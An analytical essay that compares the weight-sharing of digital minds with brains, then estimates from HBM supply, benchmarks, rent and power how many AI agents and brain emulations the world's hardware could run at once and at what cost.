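Neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton considers shared weights a major advantage of digital minds over brains. Two digital computers can run the same weights and get the same results. Many copies of a model can therefore learn from different experiences, average their weight changes, and each end up with what all of them learned.

Analog hardware could use far less energy than digital hardware, but no two analog devices behave exactly alike. Weights learned on one device would be adapted to its quirks and of little use on another. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Brains have the same problem, so people can pass on what they know only by teaching, which conveys far less information than copying weights.

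Training already works as Hinton describes. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro in steps of up to 94 million tokens. In each step, many GPUs processed different text and combined their results into a single update. But this depends on all copies starting each step from the same weights. If copies learn separately for a long time, their changes may conflict, and a plain average of their weights can perform worse than any of the individual copies.

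DeepSeek faced this problem when it trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields. To combine them, it trained one model to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. This is a form of teaching, which Hinton expects analog minds to need. Probabilities over a whole vocabulary convey much more than ordinary speech, though.

Pooling also removes the memory problem, which arises only when each copy keeps what it learns in its own weights. Once the copies have combined what they learned, they all run on the same weights again, and each needs separate memory only for its context. Emulations of different people could not pool their learning by averaging, because their synapses do not correspond. Copies of one person would have matching synapses at first, but nobody knows whether averaging the changes would give a working brain.

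### Will agents learn through notes instead?

Agents can also keep what they learn as text notes, which later sessions read. A million tokens of notes take up about 4 MB on disk and 5 GB as a V4 Pro cache, and agents that start with the same notes can share the cache. People can read the notes and correct mistakes in them. The notes also still work with a new model, whereas an adapter fits only the weights it was trained for. An operator can test shared weights once for all agents, but might have to test private weights copy by copy.

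An agent may be unable to learn skills from notes alone, just as people cannot learn to play the violin from a written description. It may need practice that changes its weights. DeepSeek trained its specialists by changing weights, even though it could have written them instructions. Notes also take up context in every session that uses them, and the agent has to find the right ones. An adapter is the same size whether it reflects a day of experience or a year. Landauer's estimate of what a person learns in a lifetime, 190 MB, is slightly less than the 209 MB adapter for V4 Pro, though an adapter might not store information efficiently enough to hold that much.

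Notes seem better for facts and anything that changes often, and weights for skills that an agent uses constantly. But skills that many agents need can go in the shared weights, because the operator can train the next version on the agents' collected notes and transcripts. Private weights would then have to hold only what an agent had learned since the last update and whatever its owner did not allow other agents to learn from.

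## How many minds could the world's fast memory run at once, and at what price?

Epoch AI estimates that the HBM shipped from 2025 to 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same memory would hold about 56,000 brain emulations at 170 TB each, or fewer than 5,000 at 2,000 TB each.

That makes about 34,000 V4 Pro agents for every 170 TB emulation. If memory were the only limit, the ratio would be about 340,000, since a V4 Pro agent with 100,000 tokens of context needs only 0.5 GB. The ratio is lower because agents run out of processing speed long before they fill the memory.

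### How much HBM there is

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. A chip designer such as NVIDIA buys the stacks and has them packaged beside a processor, mostly by TSMC in Taiwan, which calls its process CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor chips. If processors run short, AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and laptops. They already buy nearly all the HBM, so any more must come from new factories or from production lines that now make ordinary DRAM.

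Epoch measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates of $18 billion for the total market in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Output in bytes is harder to establish. MegaObzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, an article on a Russian technology site, cites Business Times for forecasts of 12 billion gigabytes from Samsung and 18 billion from SK Hynix in 2026, rising to 20 and 24 billion in 2027. The unit must be gigabits, which memory makers usually use, because 30 billion gigabytes would fill 104 million GPUs of 288 GB in 2026 alone, three times as many as Epoch's estimate implies for three years. At eight gigabits to a gigabyte, the forecasts total 3.75 exabytes (EB, or millions of terabytes) in 2026 and 5.5 EB in 2027.

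Memory bandwidth gives a rough estimate of how much fast memory shipped in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped by the five largest designers have a combined HBM bandwidth of 68 to 75 million TB/s, and that this total has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Recent NVIDIA chips can read their whole memory 28 to 42 times a second, so the total bandwidth corresponds to 1.6 to 2.7 EB of memory. At that growth rate, about three quarters of this memory shipped in the latest year. If the data run to about the end of 2025, that year's chips carried 1.2 to 2.1 EB.

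| Year | HBM | Enough for how many 288 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, all AI chips | 1.2–2.1 EB | 4–7 million |
| 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix | 3.75 EB | 13 million |
| 2027, Samsung and SK Hynix | 5.5 EB | 19 million |
| Total | 10.5–11.4 EB | 36–39 million |

Micron's output for 2026 and 2027 would come on top.

The shortage is unlikely to end soon. MegaObzor reports that the supply of silicon wafers for memory may grow by about 12 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, with about half going to HBM. The supply of other DRAM would then grow by about 15 percent a year, while demand for it grows by 22 percent. After two years, the ratio of demand to supply would have risen by 13 percent. Because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, a shortage of one tends to raise the price of both.

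### From memory to agents

Epoch's calculation has two steps:

agents = (HBM shipped / HBM per GPU) × agents per GPU

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from HBM because they consider it the bottleneck in making AI hardware. They convert projected shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent GPUs, then multiply by the number of agents each can serve. They define an agent as a single uninterrupted session on a model of the kind used in Claude Code or Codex.

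It is possible to work backwards from the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The AgentPerf benchmark found that a GB300 could serve 57.5 agents using this model, a figure that Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* also gives. If Li and Bye used it, then:

1.9 billion agents / 57.5 per GPU ≈ 33 million GPUs

33 million GPUs × 288 GB ≈ 9.5 EB

This is 9 to 16 percent below the total in the table, even before adding Micron. The difference is not alarming, because some HBM goes into other products and some packages fail in manufacturing. The 9.5 EB figure is still an inference, and Epoch may have combined a different GPU count with a different benchmark result.

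*How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, the full study listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run on frontier models. With 33 million GPUs, that is one to about five agents per GPU. The lower end matches the MLPerf result for Kimi K3, in which 48 GB300s served 48 requests at once.

Outsiders don't know the size or attention design of the leading closed models, so they can't do the calculation directly. Epoch's description lists "agent-hour costs" among its inputs, and these could help. If an agent-hour costs the operator $1, a GPU that rents for $3 an hour must serve about three agents at once.

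Li and Bye also convert the number of agents into an equivalent number of workers. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The 33 to 171 million frontier agents would therefore supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This compares only hours worked. An agent may do several hours of human work in one hour, or spend a whole day on a task that a person would have known to abandon.

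### What could change the estimate

The number of agents is calculated as if every GPU ran agents all the time, but companies also use GPUs to train models and to generate images and video. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that paying customers' work takes up only 20 percent of the computing capacity. At that share, customers could run 7 to 34 million frontier agents, or 380 million on V4 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and most of the rest belongs to companies that cannot run those labs' models without permission.

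The figure of 57.5 agents per GPU also depends on AgentPerf's fairly light workload and slowest target speed. Coding agents often have longer contexts, and each GPU would serve far fewer agents if customers wanted 100 or 300 tokens a second.

Newer chips raise the estimate. A Rubin GPU has the same 288 GB as a GB300, so a conversion by memory alone counts them as equal, but Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high on Li's index of inference performance. If half of the 33 million GPUs were Rubins, the number of V4 Pro agents would rise from 1.9 billion to about 3 billion.

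Inference capacity has been growing much faster than arithmetic, and about as fast as total HBM bandwidth. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

Most of the difference came from NVIDIA's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, they provided about 73 percent of the agent capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic. Google's TPU v7 provided another 14 percent of the agent capacity. Some of the 4.6-fold growth may not be achievable in practice, since Kimi K3's measured throughput fell far short of the index.

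Growth in total capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales continue to grow 3.3-fold a year, the total's growth will fall towards that rate, because the latest sales will make up most of the total. The move from Hopper chips to Blackwell also brought a much larger gain per GPU than the index predicts for Rubin.

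By comparison, HBM output from Samsung and SK Hynix is forecast to grow by only 47 percent from 2026 to 2027. More agents can run if there are more gigabytes or if each gigabyte is used better, but the number of emulations that fit in memory depends only on the number of gigabytes.

### Dividing the same memory among emulations

An emulation operator with all 33 million GPUs would have 9.5 EB of HBM and about 264 million TB/s of bandwidth. The next table divides both among emulations of different sizes. The speeds use the earlier assumptions for event-driven software.

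| Memory per emulation | What it includes | Number held at once | Speed, living brain = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TB | Synaptic strengths at measured precision | 95,000 | 0.03–0.08 |
| 170 TB | One byte per synapse | 56,000 | 0.04–0.13 |
| 2,000 TB | Strengths, wiring and some recent activity | 4,760 | 0.5–1.5 |
| 5,400 TB | The same without pruning, and with long-term learning | 1,760 | 1.4–4.1 |
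| 1 million TB | Small molecules in every part of every neuron | 9 | not known |

The 56,000 small emulations would run so slowly that each would experience only one to three hours a day. To think at human speed, each would have to be spread across more GPUs, leaving most of the memory empty. At 11,000 TB/s of traffic per emulation, the whole stock of GPUs could run only 2,400 to 7,200 at that speed.

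The result is similar for the larger emulations, which need 2,000 TB each. The GPUs could run between 2,400 and 4,760 of them at human speed. Bandwidth sets the lower limit and memory size the upper one. The dispute over whether a synapse needs one byte or twelve therefore matters much more for how many emulations can fit in HBM than for how many can run at human speed.

Both limits are well below the population of a small town. If Epoch's projection for frontier agents is right, the same hardware could run at least 4,600 agents for every human-speed emulation.

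The world's memory would hold 5,600 separate copies of the 1,700 TB emulation in the earlier example, or 20,000 if every ten copies shared one wiring record. The total amount of thinking would be the same either way.

An emulation needs several times as many GPUs for its memory as for its arithmetic, so a chip designed for emulation would have much more memory and bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than a GPU. Nobody sells such a chip, because no emulation exists to run on it.

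### The price of one more copy

Manufacturers do not publish HBM prices, but the earlier figures give a rough average. If AI chips took 90 percent of the HBM in 2025, total output was 1.3 to 2.3 EB. Dividing the $35 billion market by that output gives $15 to $26 per gigabyte, and the calculations below use $20. Prices in late 2026 may well be higher because of the shortage, which would raise every memory cost below proportionally.

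At $20 per gigabyte, the memory for a Kimi K3 agent with 100,000 tokens of context costs $64, and for a V4 Pro agent it costs $10. The memory for a brain emulation costs $3.4 million if the emulation needs 170 TB and $40 million if it needs 2,000 TB. Long sessions on frontier models can need caches of 40 to 100 GB, according to the newsletter article *The AI Memory Wall* by eli5defi, and that much memory would cost $800 to $2,000.

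These costs cover only the HBM, which an operator cannot buy by itself and plug in. The 288 GB on one GPU would cost about $5,800. Memory made up about 63 percent of the component cost of an AI chip in late 2025, which implies about $9,100 for all the components. The components of the 591 GPUs needed to hold a 170 TB emulation would cost $5.4 million. The chip designer's profit, the servers, the network and the building add to this.

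Rent is a better guide to what a customer would pay. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 to $13 billion a year. A GB300 system used 1.25 kilowatts per GPU in the MLPerf results. If cooling and other equipment raise that to as much as 2 kilowatts, the rent comes to between $1.40 and $3 per GPU-hour. At $3, a gigabyte of HBM costs about one cent an hour.

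| Copy | Memory at $20/GB | Rent for its share of HBM, per hour | Rent for an hour at a useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro agent | $10 | half a cent | 5 cents |
| Kimi K3 agent | $64 | 3 cents | $3 |
| Emulation, 170 TB | $3.4 million | $1,800 | $14,000–41,000 |
| Emulation, 2,000 TB | $40 million | $21,000 | $14,000–41,000 |

For agents, the last column divides the rent by the number of agents one GB300 served in the benchmarks, which was 57.5 for V4 Pro and one for K3. K3's $3 is probably too high, since the GPUs in that test were far from full and later software could serve more agents. For emulations, the column gives the cost of one hour of the emulation's own experience. The two sizes cost the same because each moves the same amount of data, with the smaller one running on fewer GPUs for longer.

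The third column is the cost of occupying fast memory, excluding computation. It accounts for a tenth of the V4 Pro agent's full cost and a hundredth of K3's. Keeping an idle emulation in HBM for an hour costs at least $1,800, so its operator would have a much stronger reason than an agent's operator to move it to flash.

Hanson expects competition to bring an emulation's wages down towards the cost of its hardware. On present chips, that cost would be at least 140 times the pay of a human professional who charges $100 an hour. Emulations could not enter the labour market on any scale until the hardware cost had fallen by two or three orders of magnitude. Software that moved 10 bytes per signal instead of 64 would cut it by almost one order of magnitude.

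Customers currently pay far more for frontier agents than the hardware costs to rent. Li and Bye calculate that if 20 percent of the capacity served customers at current API prices (the rates AI companies charge programmers), annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Twenty percent of 33 to 171 million agents, running all year, would work 58 to 300 billion hours. The implied price is $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which revenue figure is paired with which number of hours. Renting the hardware for that hour would cost $0.60 to $3 if each GPU served one to five agents.

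Part of that margin pays for training and idle GPUs. The margin is also unlikely to last if supply increases greatly. *The plunging price of thought*, another Epoch study listed on the same page, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. If that continued for the five quarters to the end of 2027, the same work would earn $110 to $220 billion instead of trillions. Revenue could still approach the higher figures if customers moved on to better, more expensive models, as they have so far.

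### Why counts based on computing power differ

Earlier estimates mostly began with processors:

copies = operations per second available / operations per second for one copy

*Counting AGIs* (2024), an essay on LessWrong, surveys the few attempts to estimate how many AIs could run at once and adds its own. It quotes one estimate of 300,000 simultaneous copies of GPT-4. According to the essay, the number matters because a hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. If only a small number could run, little would change at first.

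Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone had enough inference capacity for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. That matches the lower end of Epoch's later estimate of how many agents the world's new hardware through 2027 could run. The two studies count different things, however. A digital worker is a quantity of work that AI could do in place of a person, while an agent in the later study is a session that runs without a break and keeps a long context.

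Denain and colleagues also tried the calculation with an estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ operations per second. This put OpenAI's capacity at only about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer than their main estimate. A language model evidently needs much less computation than a brain is thought to need for the tasks the model can do.

The brain-based method, which divides the world's computing power by a brain's, gives a much higher count of emulations than memory allows. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s by December 2027. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what a brain might do, so by this method the world could run 100 million brains. But one H100 has less than a two-thousandth of the 170 TB of memory an emulation needs.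 Together, 100 million real H100s would have 8 EB of HBM, enough for about 47,000 emulations.

For agents, the error is in the same direction but has different causes. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so 30 tokens a second take 2.2 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one H100-class processor could serve 450 agents. AgentPerf found that an H200, which has the same processor and more memory, could serve 1.4 agents running the newer V4 Pro. The models differ, but most of the gap comes from work that the simple division leaves out, including processing long contexts, reading caches and exchanging data between chips.

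Faster agents write more text per cache, which complicates the comparison further. *AI 2027* forecasts that a leading company will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second each. Together they would write as much as 23 million agents at 30 tokens a second, but they would need only a million caches. If each cache were the size of K3's, they would take up 3,200 TB in total, less than two emulations at 2,000 TB each. The scenario assumes specialised inference chips for most of this work, since ordinary GPUs cannot produce tokens that fast for many users.

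A count based on benchmarks, like Epoch's, avoids most of these errors because the measured result already includes every delay, but it applies to only one model, one workload and one target speed. The 1.9 billion and 33 million figures differ by a factor of nearly 60 on the same hardware.

### When something else runs out first

The supply of HBM limits how many GPUs companies can make, but the amount on each GPU does not limit how many V4 Pro agents it can run. The benchmark's 57.5 agents per GPU take up about 8 GB of the GPU's 288 GB, and its share of the model's weights in a full rack takes another 12 GB. The memory on 33 million GPUs could hold about 18 billion V4 Pro agents with 100,000 tokens each, nearly ten times as many as the GPUs could run.

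Designers could respond by putting less HBM on each GPU and making more GPUs. Halving the memory per chip would double the number of chips, if TSMC could package them, but each would have about half the bandwidth, because bandwidth depends on the number of stacks. This would suit small, efficient models. Bigger models with long contexts would lose more, and emulations would gain nothing, because they need the same number of stacks no matter how many processors the stacks are spread across.

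Packaging may have been as tight a limit as memory in 2025, because the four designers used over 90 percent of both. According to Epoch, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Processor chips are unlikely to be the limit before 2028, because AI takes such a small share of them, but they might be later. The interview with Dylan Patel names ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, as the top constraint by 2030.

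Electricity is the other possible limit. NVIDIA suggests using AgentPerf's results per megawatt to estimate how many agents a given power supply could support. At 61,400 agents per megawatt, 1.9 billion V4 Pro agents need 31 gigawatts, or about 16 watts each. The MLPerf figure of 1.25 kilowatts per GPU gives 41 gigawatts for the same 33 million GPUs. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic together would add about four gigawatts in 2026. The whole stock of GPUs would need eight to ten times that.

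Rubin GPUs will be considerably harder to supply with power than present ones. Dylan Patel does not expect power in the United States to be a problem, and he may be right for the present generation. The Rubin system in the MLPerf results had 3.2 kilowatts per GPU with the same amount of memory as present GPUs, so each exabyte of HBM would require about two and a half times as much electricity. If all 5.5 EB of the HBM forecast for 2027 went into Rubin GPUs, those 19 million chips alone would need 61 gigawatts. An operator short of power could run the chips more slowly, which would slow agents somewhat but would not reduce the number of emulations in memory.

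Construction adds delay even where enough power is available. Li and Bye warn that data centres may not be ready when the chips arrive. Some chips have already waited for other reasons, with about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the start of 2026, according to a Reuters report that Epoch cites. A projection from HBM shipments through 2027 is therefore better read as an estimate of how many agents might run in 2028.

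It is less certain that customers will want that many. Agents already use about five times as many tokens as people on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models (7.3 trillion against 1.4 trillion; Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Most of those tokens are old context that the agents reread, which increases the demand for cache memory more than it increases the work done. Li and Bye calculate that if AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, that would pay for only 19 to 38 percent of the capacity the companies set aside for customers.
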